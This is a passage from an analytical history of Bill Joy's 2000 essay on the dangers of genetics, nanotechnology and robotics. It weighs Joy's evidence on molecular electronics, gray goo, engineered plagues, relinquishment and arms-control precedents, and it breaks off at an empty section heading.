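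The one answer Joy recorded came from Danny Hillis. Hillis had cofounded Thinking Machines Corporation, which built a powerful supercomputer with many processors working in parallel, and had started the Long Now Foundation, which was building a clock to last 10,000 years. Joy flew to Los Angeles just to have dinner with Hillis and his wife, Pati, and went through what he called his "now-familiar routine". Hillis answered quickly that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

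Joy was surprised at first, but decided he should not have been, because Kurzweil's book had quoted Hillis as saying he would accept a body of silicon if it let him live to 200.

The reply that change will be gradual and people will get used to it fails against Kaczynski, because his argument also relies on gradual change. People get used to delegating each new decision to machines, and that is how they come to depend on them. Slow change does give people time to notice trouble and turn back. But turning back gets harder with every step, and if the difficulty grows faster than the evidence of trouble, the extra time does not help. Getting used to something is also a poor test of whether it is good, since the altered people Kaczynski describes are completely used to their lives.

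Joy says, however, that Hillis was answering Kurzweil's scenario of people merging with machines, not Kaczynski, and the reply is much better as a response to that scenario. If people gradually become the machines, there may be no separate humans left at their mercy. A medieval farmer would probably have been horrified by our dependence on distant power stations, but most people today would not want to return to the farmer's life. People in 2100 may be just as unwilling to return to ours.

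Hillis's answer does not address whether people would have any choice. Moravec thought they would not have much. In the long run, he wrote in "Immortality and Impermanence", survival "requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep raising the standard. Someone who wanted to stay human would fall behind, even if everyone else changed slowly. Hillis seemed to Joy to be at peace with the process and its risks, but Joy still was not after their dinner.

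While thinking about Kurzweil, Kaczynski and Moravec, Joy remembered Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*, a novel he had read almost twenty years earlier. In it, a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a plague he has designed. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy wrote. He was now using Kaczynski as an example of what one angry and capable person will do with the means available. This example mattered more to the rest of the essay than the three paragraphs about machines.

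## What changed his mind about nanotechnology and genetics

Joy had paid little attention to thinking robots before 1998, but he had read about nanotechnology with delight in the mid-1980s and warned about its ethics in 1989. Soon afterwards he stopped taking it seriously because physicists told him it might not work. In the summer of 1999 another physicist persuaded him to take it seriously again. His fear of genetic engineering has a shorter history, and he offered much less evidence for it.

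### Drexler's utopia and the physicists' doubts

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* won Joy over. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote the foreword and called the book's thinking "technically sound". Drexler described a future in which assemblers made almost anything cheaply and cured almost any disease. In a later book, *Unbounding the Future*, he and his co-authors imagined assemblers making pocket supercomputers for no more than the cost of wood and bringing back extinct species.

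All this made Joy relax. If such progress was coming anyway, he saw less reason to solve present problems or stay up all night working on them. He enjoyed telling people who had never heard of nanotechnology about the wonders Drexler described. He then gave them homework, which was to use nanotechnology to create a vampire and, for extra credit, an antidote.

In October 1989 Joy spoke at the first conference on nanotechnology. Drexler chaired it, and the Foresight Institute, which he had started to prepare society for nanotechnology, co-sponsored it. About 150 people came, according to the Foresight Institute's *1989*, a short history of the event. Joy quoted one sentence of his talk in the essay: "We can't simply do our science and not worry about these ethical issues." Ethics may have been a small part of the talk. The programme preserved by the Foresight Institute lists it as "What could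 we do with a trillion processors?", and the conference report written that December quoted him on computing power. But he cites a page for the warning in the conference proceedings, published in 1992, so he did not invent it with hindsight.

Joy then talked to physicists, who convinced him that nanotechnology "might not even work", or at least not soon. He did not name them or give their reasons in the essay, so readers can't tell whether the news of 1999 resolved their objections. Shortly after those conversations, he moved to Colorado and shifted his work to internet software.

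The essay is not quite consistent about what he believed over the next ten years. Joy says he already knew in the autumn of 1998 that nanotechnology was giving people the power to remake the world, but later in the essay he says he changed his opinion of it "radically" in the summer of 1999. Perhaps he had thought of it as powerful but a long way off.

### What the experiments had shown

Brosl Hasslacher was one of two physicists who had introduced Joy to chaos theory in the early 1980s. Joy believed that the big advances in information technology came from physical scientists rather than computer scientists or engineers, so he was ready to listen when Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics was now practical. Joy did not say which results Hasslacher had in mind, but several recent experiments had made the field look much more serious.

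*Computing With Molecules* (Reed and Tour, 2000) described these experiments for general readers. Mark Reed, an electrical engineer at Yale, was the other scientist teaching Joy about the subject, and James Tour was a chemist at Rice University. In 1996 a group at Pennsylvania State University scattered a few conducting molecules through a layer of insulating ones. They held the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can sense single atoms, over one of the conducting molecules and found that it carried current better than its neighbours.

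Reed, Zhou and colleagues measured the current through a single molecule, a ring of carbon atoms with sulfur at both ends, and reported the experiment in *Conductance of a Molecular Junction* in 1997. Sulfur sticks to gold, so the molecules attached across the gap between two gold electrodes. Reed and Tour say that at five volts, one molecule carried about 0.2 microamperes, or roughly a trillion electrons a second in single file. The same year, two groups made molecular diodes, which let current through in only one direction.

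A computer also needs switches. On 16 July 1999, *Science* published *Electronically Configurable Molecular-Based Logic Gates*, by Collier, Wong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Hewlett-Packard. The team sandwiched a layer of rotaxanes, one molecule thick, between crossed metal wires. A rotaxane is shaped like a dumbbell with rings trapped around the bar. Each junction started closed, letting current pass. Applying 0.7 volts or more in the opposite direction changed the molecules chemically and cut the current by a factor of 60 to 80. The team wired several junctions together to make an AND gate, which gives a high output only if both inputs are on, and an OR gate, which needs only one.

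These switches were still far from a molecular computer. Each contained several million molecules and worked only once, because nothing could close it again. Such a switch can store a fixed program but can't serve as working memory.

Later that year Reed's and Tour's groups reported a switch that could turn on and off repeatedly. It used about 1,000 molecules in a hole 30 nanometres wide and passed over 1,000 times more current when on than when off. A month later they described a modified molecule that stored a bit for nearly ten minutes. The memory chips of the time held a bit for only a few milliseconds before a circuit had to refresh it.

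Joy had made up his mind before the reversible switch appeared in *Science* in November. In a talk on 2 October 1999, he was already forecasting what people could build by 2029. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed the talk as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). Reed may have told him about the new switch before it was published, but if Joy was relying on published work, the best switch he knew of worked only once.

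Calling the technology practical was therefore too optimistic. In June 2000, Reed and Tour wrote that nobody had yet made a molecular transistor, in which one terminal controls the current between two others and can amplify it. Nobody knew how to connect huge numbers of molecular devices either, and Reed and Tour could not say whether anyone ever would. James Heath, who led the UCLA chemists with Fraser Stoddart, wrote in a text published by IUPAC, the international chemists' union, that an efficient machine still needed a robust switch and a way to manufacture from the bottom up.

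Teramac offered a better way to handle the many faulty parts that chemical manufacture produces. Some of the rotaxane team had worked on this supercomputer, which was built from partly defective components and used software to find the bad ones and connect the rest.

Joy's informants also had money at stake. Markoff reported in *The New York Times* on 23 March 2000 (*Molecular Structure Used in Circuit System*) that Hasslacher, Reed and Tour were among the founders of Molecular Electronics Corp., which had been "quietly" set up in December. The company had no working prototype but expected working models in 18 to 24 months. Its first investors put up $7.65 million, according to the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Electronics Corp. secures additional angel financing* (2002).

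This does not mean that Hasslacher misled Joy. The company came after their conversation, and he may have helped found it because he believed what he had said. But scientists who are about to start a company are not the most detached judges of whether their technology is ready. Joy did not mention the company in the essay, and he may not have known about it. (By November 2002, Tour was telling Semiconductor Digest (2002) that a frontal assault on the silicon industry was "destined to fail".)

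### A million times by 2030

Joy's earlier belief that silicon would run into trouble around 2010 was common. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, gave the same date for when optical lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with light, would reach its theoretical limits. Reed and Tour reported that many experts expected progress to stop by about 2015, when a single chip factory would cost nearly $200 billion.

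After hearing Hasslacher's news, Joy dropped this limit from his forecast and expected computing power to keep growing at the Moore's law rate, or faster, for another thirty years. Doubling every 18 months would produce his millionfold gain by 2030, but only a factor of about 100 would come in the first ten years. If silicon stopped improving in 2010, molecular electronics would have to supply the remaining factor of 10,000 over the next twenty years.

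There was enough room for it on a chip. Reed and Tour estimated that even after a dozen more years of shrinking, a silicon transistor would take up over 60,000 times the area of a molecular device. Heat was a bigger problem. A processor with 10 million transistors already gave off almost 100 watts, close to the most that the technology could stand. A molecular device running at the same speed at room temperature would give off at least 50 picowatts, so the same 100 watts would be enough for

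100 ÷ (50 × 10⁻¹²) = 2 × 10¹² devices.

That is 200,000 times as many as on the processor, though Reed and Tour rounded the ratio down to about 100,000. If computing power rises in proportion to the number of devices, a single chip would fall short of Joy's millionfold increase by a factor of five to ten. Several chips in one machine, or a design that wasted less energy, might make up the difference. So his figure was not absurd, but it was at the optimistic end of what one of his informants thought physics would allow.

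The timing is harder to defend. Calculations about size and heat can show that there is room for progress, but not when it will happen. Reed and Tour put the doubling time at 18 to 24 months, and at 24 months the millionfold gain arrives in 2040. More importantly, Moore's law described an established industry that kept improving something it already sold. Molecular electronics had no product and would have to replace silicon within about ten years, then improve just as fast.

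### From faster circuits to assemblers

Joy also concluded from the same news that the breakthrough leading to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". This conclusion goes much further beyond the evidence than his forecast about computers, because a molecule that switches a current doesn't build anything.

Molecular switches and assemblers even work in opposite ways. To make the switches, chemists produce vast numbers of identical molecules by ordinary synthesis, much as drug companies do. They then dip a gold surface into the solution, and the molecules arrange themselves on it. "We're working with laboratory beakers," Hasslacher told Markoff. An assembler would have to pick up each piece and place it according to a program, so it would need arms and tools that the switch experiments didn't.

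An assembler would also need a tiny computer to control it. Molecular electronics might have provided one, but designers had already proposed using a mechanical computer. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes a minimal assembler of about 86 million atoms, some 70 million of which belong to its mechanical computer. Better circuits would therefore have solved a problem that already had a proposed solution, while the assembler's arms still existed only as designs.

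Joy's best argument for the connection was that molecular electronics would become "enormously lucrative" within the decade and draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology. There were signs of this by August 2000, when HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000) reported dozens of projects, some at IBM and Motorola, and a federal nanotechnology programme of almost $500 million a year. But "nanotechnology" had become a broad label, and money for circuits would not necessarily reach people working on assemblers. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* notes that little research on the actual design of assemblers had begun by 1998.

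Joy also told Walker that nanotechnology was "very much a computational science", so faster computers should help people design molecular machines. They probably would, but someone would still have to build the first machine without an assembler.

The switch experiments therefore only weakly support Joy's second conclusion. They are evidence against the view that engineers could never make useful devices out of molecules, which is perhaps what the physicists had told him around 1990. But if the physicists had instead doubted that a machine could place atoms one at a time, as the chemist Richard Smalley later did in public, a molecular switch did not address their objection.

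### Gray goo

Convinced that nanotechnology was coming after all, Joy reread *Engines of Creation*. He was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers, including "engines of destruction", even though he says he had been "acutely aware" of clear dangers in 1989. Drexler's warnings, by then more than ten years old, frightened Joy in 1999 because he now thought the machines might exist in his lifetime.

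The best-known of these dangers is gray goo, the destruction of the biosphere by assemblers that copy themselves without control. In a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler estimated how fast a replicator might multiply. He calculated that the assembler arms, other machinery and a simple computer would total less than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, and the copy would then start copying itself too.

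A version that Drexler described to students at Stanford in 1988 would weigh about ten gigadaltons, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which is roughly the weight of a very small bacterium. Starting with one such machine, 1,000-second doublings give these totals:

| Time | Doublings | Number of machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | about 1 milligram |
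| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | about 1 tonne |
| 38 hours | 138 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | about the mass of the Earth |

After ten hours the machines are barely visible, and little more than a day later they have consumed the planet. The last row could never happen because the machines would run out of material and energy first, and later writers worked out how those limits would slow them down. But the early rows explain why Joy thought a laboratory accident might be enough to cause a catastrophe. By the time anyone noticed a problem, there could already be billions of machines.

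The calculation shows how quickly a working replicator could spread if it always had what it needed. A machine that runs on purified chemicals in a tank would stop working outside it. To threaten the biosphere, a replicator would have to live on whatever it found outdoors, like the "tough omnivorous 'bacteria'" in the Drexler passage Joy quoted. Nobody would build that ability into a factory machine without a reason. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported that Drexler was by then arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines at all.

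Joy also considered deliberate misuse. He thought it much easier to find destructive uses for nanotechnology than constructive ones. He added that an attacker would not have to be suicidal, since someone could design a device to attack only one region or only people with certain genes. He cited no source for this claim about selective weapons, and a replicator that reliably spares some people is presumably harder to make than one that kills indiscriminately.

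The name "gray goo" is partly a joke, since the machines need not be gray or gooey. The point of the name is that replicators could outcompete every living thing and still be less interesting than crabgrass. Moravec could take comfort in the thought that robots would carry on something of humanity, which gray goo would not do.

### Crops, peptides and a novel

Much of what Joy cited on genetic engineering was about food. His friend Amory Lovins, who worked on energy efficiency, and Hunter Lovins had complained in an editorial called "A Tale of Two Botanies" that "the new botany aligns the development of plants with their economic, not evolutionary, success". They meant that companies were now selecting plants for profit, replacing natural selection for survival. According to figures Joy took from the editorial, the American agriculture department had approved about 50 engineered crops for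 unlimited release, and over half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn contained genes from other forms of life.

He then read an opposing article by Gregg Easterbrook in *The New York Times* of 19 November 1999. According to its headline, rice would have built-in vitamin A "unless the Luddites win". Joy objected to the word "Luddites", but he agreed that the rice was probably a good thing if its developers took care over the risks of moving genes between species.

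Joy's main concern, which he called "narrower", was that genetic engineering gives people the power to create a White Plague, whether in a weapons programme, by accident or as an act of terrorism. The name comes from Frank Herbert's novel, whose plague kills selectively. The figures on soybeans show that moving genes between species had become routine, but neither they nor the novel show that a person could design a germ that spreads easily and kills most of those it infects.

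Joy's remaining source in biology was a 1996 note in *Nature* by Stuart Kauffman, "Self-Replication: Even Peptides Do It". A peptide is a short chain of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Kauffman discussed a peptide of 32 amino acids that speeds up the formation of more copies of itself. He thought it might hint at self-reproducing systems built on much more varied chemistry than the base-pairing of DNA. Joy concluded that self-replication might be more fundamental than people had thought, and therefore harder or even impossible to control. That doesn't follow, because a peptide that helps to copy itself in a laboratory still needs the right ingredients, and even if many kinds of molecule can do the same, that is little evidence that any of them could survive outside.

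This evidence is thin compared with what he had for computing, where he could draw on decades of measurements, his own work on three processor designs and conversations with people running the experiments. He cited a talk on biological weapons by the biologist Matthew Meselson, but only in a passage about treaties. He did not estimate how much skill, money or time it would take to engineer an epidemic.

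Joy came closer to an argument of his own in the interview with Walker, where he said that biologists dreamed of doing genetic engineering on computers. As the work moved from the laboratory to computers, he said, the barrier to entry would fall and eventually disappear "completely". He knew how quickly computing gets cheaper, so he was well placed to judge that part of the argument. But the barrier also depends on how much laboratory work remains once the design is finished, and he admitted that biologists still needed experiments.

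The fear of an engineered virus had the least evidence behind it, but it may have been the most realistic of the three. Nobody had built an assembler or an intelligent robot, while viruses already copied themselves and some killed millions of people, so an engineer would only have to make an existing one more dangerous.

By the time he spoke to Walker, Joy was more worried about a normal business venture going disastrously wrong than about a "James Bond megalomaniac." The crops the Lovinses wrote about, which ordinary companies were growing across whole countries, illustrate that worry better than Herbert's mad biologist does.

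## The essay's argument, from self-replication to relinquishment

Joy scattered the steps of his argument through a long memoir, with autobiography and history in between. Put in order, they are:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves, so one accident or attack can grow far beyond its original size.
2. Using these technologies takes knowledge, but no rare materials or large facilities.
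3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction that once took a government.
4. Companies are developing the technologies for profit and in competition with one another, so nobody is in control of the pace.
5. Neither leaving Earth nor building defensive shields will protect people.
6. The only realistic course left is relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

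Joy called the danger knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD). Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects* reports that Joy used the phrase "knowledge-based weapons of mass destruction" in a speech at Harvard. Knowledge puts the means within a small group's reach, and self-replication spreads the harm without further effort from the group. Someone who releases a contagious germ, for example, needs only enough to infect the first few people. Joy told Walker that a nation, a company or one person could start the disaster, with good intentions or bad, or by accident.

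Joy had given a shorter version of the argument in his October 1999 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He already expected the new technologies to be small, portable and usable by small groups. But he did not name self-replication as their common feature, and he asked for a discussion about the future without proposing that anyone give up research. He may have left these points out because the talk was brief.

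At a conference in Maine later in 2000, Joy compared the situation to giving everyone on a plane a button that could crash it, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Our changing face* (2000) reported. Suppose that a million people could start a deadly epidemic, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them would do it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

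If only a thousand people had the means, the chance would be 0.1 percent. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on how many people have the means, and Joy did not estimate that number in the essay.

### How the argument applies to each technology

The argument's first step holds in genetics because germs already copy themselves. The claim that knowledge is enough is doubtful, since a few people with published instructions would still have to grow the organism, keep it alive and find out whether it spreads.

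Almost everything in nanotechnology depends on self-replication. If someone built an assembler that could copy itself from common materials, factories would soon be unnecessary, and anyone who obtained one assembler could make as many as they liked. But the first one would presumably come from a well-funded laboratory after years of work. Until then, a small group could do nothing with the right knowledge alone.

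Robotics is the worst fit for Joy's idea of knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD). He feared that robots would replace humans, but he did not describe a small group using them for mass murder. He thought it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a species of robots making evolved copies of themselves. But robots need processors, which come from enormously expensive chip factories, so building robots would require very large facilities unless assemblers came first. An intelligent program could copy itself across a network without a factory, but Joy worried about copying in the physical world.

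Commerce matters most in robotics, where companies improve their machines because each improvement sells. Joy warned that "small, individually sensible advances" add up to great power and great danger, which resembles the drift into dependence that Kaczynski described. A government can treat someone who makes a plague as a criminal, but a company that sells a slightly better robot has done nothing wrong, so this danger calls for a different remedy.

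### The contrast with older weapons

Joy set GNR against the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century.

| | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | GNR technologies |
|---|---|---|
| What they require | Rare materials, protected information or large-scale work | Knowledge |
| Who develops them | Mostly government laboratories, for military use | Almost entirely companies |
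| What one use does | A bomb explodes once | Copies can keep spreading |
| Telling weapons work from civilian work | Fairly easy for nuclear technology | Hard |

Biological weapons belong with both the weapons of the twentieth century and the self-replicating technologies of the twenty-first, because plague and smallpox spread from person to person without any genetic engineering. Joy grouped them with the older weapons because biological programmes tended to need large-scale activities. On that view, genetic engineering makes old weapons cheaper to produce and possibly more dangerous. That helps his case, since the danger is plainly real, but it makes the difference between the two centuries' technologies less sharp than he claimed.

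Joy also overstated the role of companies. The American government was spending heavily on nanotechnology, and a government that pays for research can attach conditions to it. But he was right that no single government could cancel these technologies the way it could cancel a weapons programme. He also thought companies had little reason to warn anyone, because "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers".

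### The Manhattan Project as a warning

Joy took his main historical lesson from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the work at Los Alamos, feared Hitler might get the bomb first. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason for building it, and some physicists felt the work should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing, so that the United Nations, which was about to form, would know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy found this reason strange. He thought the project more likely continued because of its momentum, with the first test nearly ready.

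Joy also wrote that the physicists went ahead despite a possible catastrophe. Edward Teller had calculated that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and Teller said he was later able to rule it out. Joy gave no source for the figure. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, that chance is an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. But the physicists had at least looked for the danger beforehand and checked their calculations, which is more than Joy thought the developers of GNR were doing.

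Within a month of the test, the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Joy quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's explanation that "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". Oppenheimer then worked on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that countries hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. Joy counted this as a form of relinquishment. The Baruch Plan, which grew out of the report, went to the United Nations in June 1946, but the members never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, which Joy judged about fifteen years too late.

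The history of the atomic bomb is good evidence that a project can outlive its purpose, but it gives less reason to hope that relinquishment would work. A few officials could have stopped the bomb in 1945 because one government was paying for all of it, but nobody had that kind of authority over genetics or robotics. The Baruch Plan failed even though only one country had the weapon and there were few governments to persuade.

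Joy saw the difficulty and admitted that the situation in 1945 had been simpler. But he thought it helped that no enemy was forcing people to hurry. The builders of the atomic bomb had been at war, whereas people were pursuing GNR out of habit, desire and economic competition. He warned, however, that an arms race over GNR might begin and would be very hard to end.

### Where the extinction estimates come from

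Joy cited two estimates of the risk of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 percent or more in his 1996 book *The End of the World*. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy pointed out that neither estimate included horrible outcomes short of extinction.

Leslie's 30 percent estimate was a personal judgement he made after surveying many possible dangers, since nobody can measure how often species like ours destroy themselves. Joy did not mention that it covered the next five centuries, and the figure sounds much more urgent without the dates. If the risk is the same in each century, 30 percent over five centuries comes to about 7 percent a century, or 2 percent over the thirty years that most concerned Joy. Leslie did not say the risk was constant, and someone who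 expects the danger to peak soon would put more of it in the near future.

Joy noted that Leslie's estimate would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the doomsday argument. Brandon Carter, who originated it, argued that we should be reluctant to think we are among the very earliest people who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that humanity will either die out after 200 billion births or spread through the galaxy and reach 200 trillion. If a person's place in the order of births is like a random draw, being among the first 200 billion is certain if humanity dies out early and has a one in a thousand chance if it spreads. Someone who first gave early extinction a 1 percent chance should then raise that to about 91 percent.

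The result depends on treating one's birth as a random draw, which many philosophers reject. It also depends on the starting estimate of 1 percent, and in the passage Joy quoted, Leslie said that the argument cannot produce an estimate by itself. In his October talk, Joy called the argument "controversial" but used it to support the suspicion that we live at a uniquely dangerous time.

Kurzweil's figure is vaguer. It has no date, and "better than even" could mean 51 percent or 99 percent. Still, the two estimates show that a philosopher who had studied extinction and an enthusiast for the new technologies both took the possibility seriously. That may be enough to justify caution, since with six billion people alive in 2000, even a 1 percent chance of extinction meant an expected loss of 60 million lives. But we can't tell from the estimates how much of the risk comes from GNR or how much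 of it relinquishment would remove.

### Why not leave Earth or build a shield?

Some people answered such estimates by proposing to colonize the galaxy as quickly as possible, using von Neumann probes that hop from star to star and copy themselves on the way. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the majority of humanity left behind, and whether the travellers would take their problems with them. He could have added that the plan relies on self-replicating machines, the kind of technology people would be trying to escape.

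Joy's case against shields began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions about it, thought that local defences might let through only a few percent of the missiles, at vast expense, but that a national shield was nonsense. A leaky shield is even less useful against something that copies itself. If a defence destroys 99 percent of a swarm of replicators once and then stops, the survivors need fewer than seven doublings to recover, which takes less than two hours at Drexler's rate of 1,000 seconds per doubling.

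Drexler had proposed using nanotechnology to build an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that an immune system can attack the body it protects, and that nothing could prevent this one from attacking the biosphere. Such a shield would have to work all over the world and act faster than people could give it orders. It might also have to copy itself, in which case it would have most of the properties that make gray goo frightening. Joy was right to worry that the shield's failure could be as bad as the attack it was meant to stop, but "nothing could prevent" is too strong, because he did not examine a particular design.

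He then extended the objection to robotics and genetic engineering in two sentences. He claimed that nobody could build shields against them in time, and that the side effects of developing such shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He gave no example of a shield against robots. The claim about side effects is mostly wrong for defenses against disease.

Most vaccines do not spread from person to person, so a bad one harms only the people who receive it. The live polio vaccine is an exception, because its weakened virus occasionally spreads and regains its strength, a small version of the failure Joy feared. A vaccine also does not have to be perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an epidemic shrinks once more than two-thirds of people are immune, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average. Vaccination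 helped to wipe out smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Other defences against disease, such as clean water, masks and quick tests, have even less potential to cause a disaster.

Joy had a stronger point about time. A new virus can spread around the world in months, but in 2000 a new vaccine usually took years to develop, and an attacker could choose a germ that existing vaccines did not stop. Some defensive research also helps attackers, because studying how a virus might escape a vaccine can help someone make one that does. These are good reasons to prepare early and to be careful about particular experiments, but they do not make vaccines as dangerous as plagues. In Reiss's interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), Joy himself said that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start".

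### What Joy wanted people to give up

Joy did not want to abandon all three fields. He wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies", but he never listed them, which left a major gap in the proposal. "Relinquishment" could mean banning assemblers that can survive outdoors, which would give up very little because nobody knew how to build one, or banning research on how viruses spread between people, which would also stop useful medical work. Kurzweil later argued for a narrower version.

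Joy knew that he was going against a long tradition of valuing knowledge. He quoted Aristotle's remark that all men by nature desire to know, and accepted that societies rightly value open access to information. But he argued that people must reconsider even this value if unlimited knowledge puts everyone in clear danger of extinction. He also hoped that people might come to want different things, and drew on four utopias described by the French writer Jacques Attali, based on eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity. Joy thought Kurzweil was pursuing eternity through robotics. He himself preferred fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others.

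Joy wanted relinquishment to be backed by checks that companies and laboratories had stopped the forbidden work. He took the verification system for biological weapons as his model, but expected to need it "on an unprecedented scale", in cyberspace as well as in physical facilities. He recognized that checking becomes harder as forbidden work more closely resembles permitted work. An atomic test releases radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a laboratory making a virus deadlier may have the same equipment as one developing a vaccine.

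Joy argued that companies would also have to open their work to outsiders instead of keeping trade secrets, presumably with new forms of intellectual property protection to compensate. Patents already work a little like this, since an inventor publishes the details in return for a temporary monopoly. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

But openness conflicts with the idea of KMD. If knowledge alone is enough to kill millions, publishing what every laboratory is doing could help the people Joy wanted to stop. One answer is to let inspectors see everything but swear them to secrecy. Joy did not say this in the essay, but he later accepted more secrecy. The Foresight Institute's *bill joy in nyt require insurance for risky research* quotes him suggesting that some knowledge, including the code for the plague or the flu, might not be made public. Scientific guilds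 could refuse to give a company such information.

Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to expose violations even when doing so harmed them badly. Hans Bethe, a senior member of the Manhattan Project, had already called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. In *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, Regan (2000) explained where to get copies of an existing oath. He also described a fund for institutes that would employ "refugee" scientists, and said that four or five such institutes existed in Europe. These jobs matter because a scientist who refuses an assignment or exposes an employer may soon be out of work. An oath would do little to stop a terrorist, but it might prevent some accidents and encourage someone inside a secret programme to talk.

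The essay contains no draft treaty and no timetable. Joy told Reiss that the essay would have been less striking if he had proposed solutions. Shortly after it came out, he published a short list of suggestions as an opinion article in *The Washington Post*, which he wished had received more attention. In October 2000, Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, still found few practical proposals in the essay beyond relinquishment, though he knew that Joy had been writing follow-up articles and giving talks.

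Joy came to favour compulsory insurance, among other measures. He complained to Reiss that markets put money into dangerous fields "because they don't have to pay the bill". If companies had to insure against catastrophe, the risky ones would face higher costs, and some might not find investors. But in a note to the essay, Joy had cited David Forrest's argument that no developer of nanotechnology could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. Insurance has the same problem, since nobody would survive to collect the payout. It could still discourage work that causes smaller accidents, some of which might have become large ones.

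### The precedent of biological weapons

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. Joy explained that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so a country that develops them may end up arming terrorists and hostile states. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons could come next and help build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies". He thought that cutting the world's arsenals to 100 warheads would be considerably easier and would be enough to remove the threat of extinction.

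The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then broke it. During the 1970s it expanded a secret programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, and Ken Alibek, a former leader of the programme, published a book about it in 1999. Joy's essay mentions none of this, although it cites a talk on biological weapons by Matthew Meselson, who had led the scientists who traced the deaths to the plant.

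The omission is serious, because the Soviet programme shows how easily a country can cheat. The convention had no inspectors, and for years other governments could not prove the cheating. The programme had tens of thousands of employees. A small group could hide its work more easily, and Joy believed that a small group could cause mass destruction.

The American decision was also much easier than the one Joy wanted. The United States had nuclear weapons and could do without biological ones, and no industry depended on selling them. The country gave up a use of biology but kept studying dangerous germs for defence, while Joy was proposing limits on knowledge itself. The timing also differed. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* noted that the lesson of weapons treaties did not cover the most provocative part of his argument, that people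 should stand back from a technology before it exists. Robotics and genetic engineering already had so much momentum that their advance seemed inevitable, while most practical uses of nanotechnology were still unproved.

Joy's best reply would be that giving up biological weapons made sense for the United States even if the Soviet Union cheated. A large American programme would have produced more deadly strains, more people who knew how to make them and more chances for an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. If two programmes each carry the same small risk of disaster, closing one roughly halves the total. He could add that the Soviet deception supports his call for verification. The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, so it is a better model for his proposal.

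This reply makes a reasonable case for relinquishment as a way to reduce the danger, but it weakens Joy's case against shields. He dismissed them partly because a missile defence that lets a few warheads through does not save the country. If relinquishment is worthwhile even though some people will cheat, a vaccine that protects most people is worthwhile too, especially when someone does cheat.

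## Publication and the first public debates

The April issue of *Wired* went on sale on Monday 13 March 2000, and Markoff (2000) reported on Joy's essay in *The New York Times* the same day. Between then and Friday, Joy appeared on NPR, CNN, Fox News, *Good Morning America*, *Charlie Rose* and Canadian television, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*, a brief article that treated him as a local success story.

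Both writers gave the essay's length as 20,000 words, but the published text has about 11,000. Markoff did not say where he got the number. It may have come from *Wired*'s publicity or a longer draft, and the second writer may have copied it from Markoff.

### What the newspapers picked out

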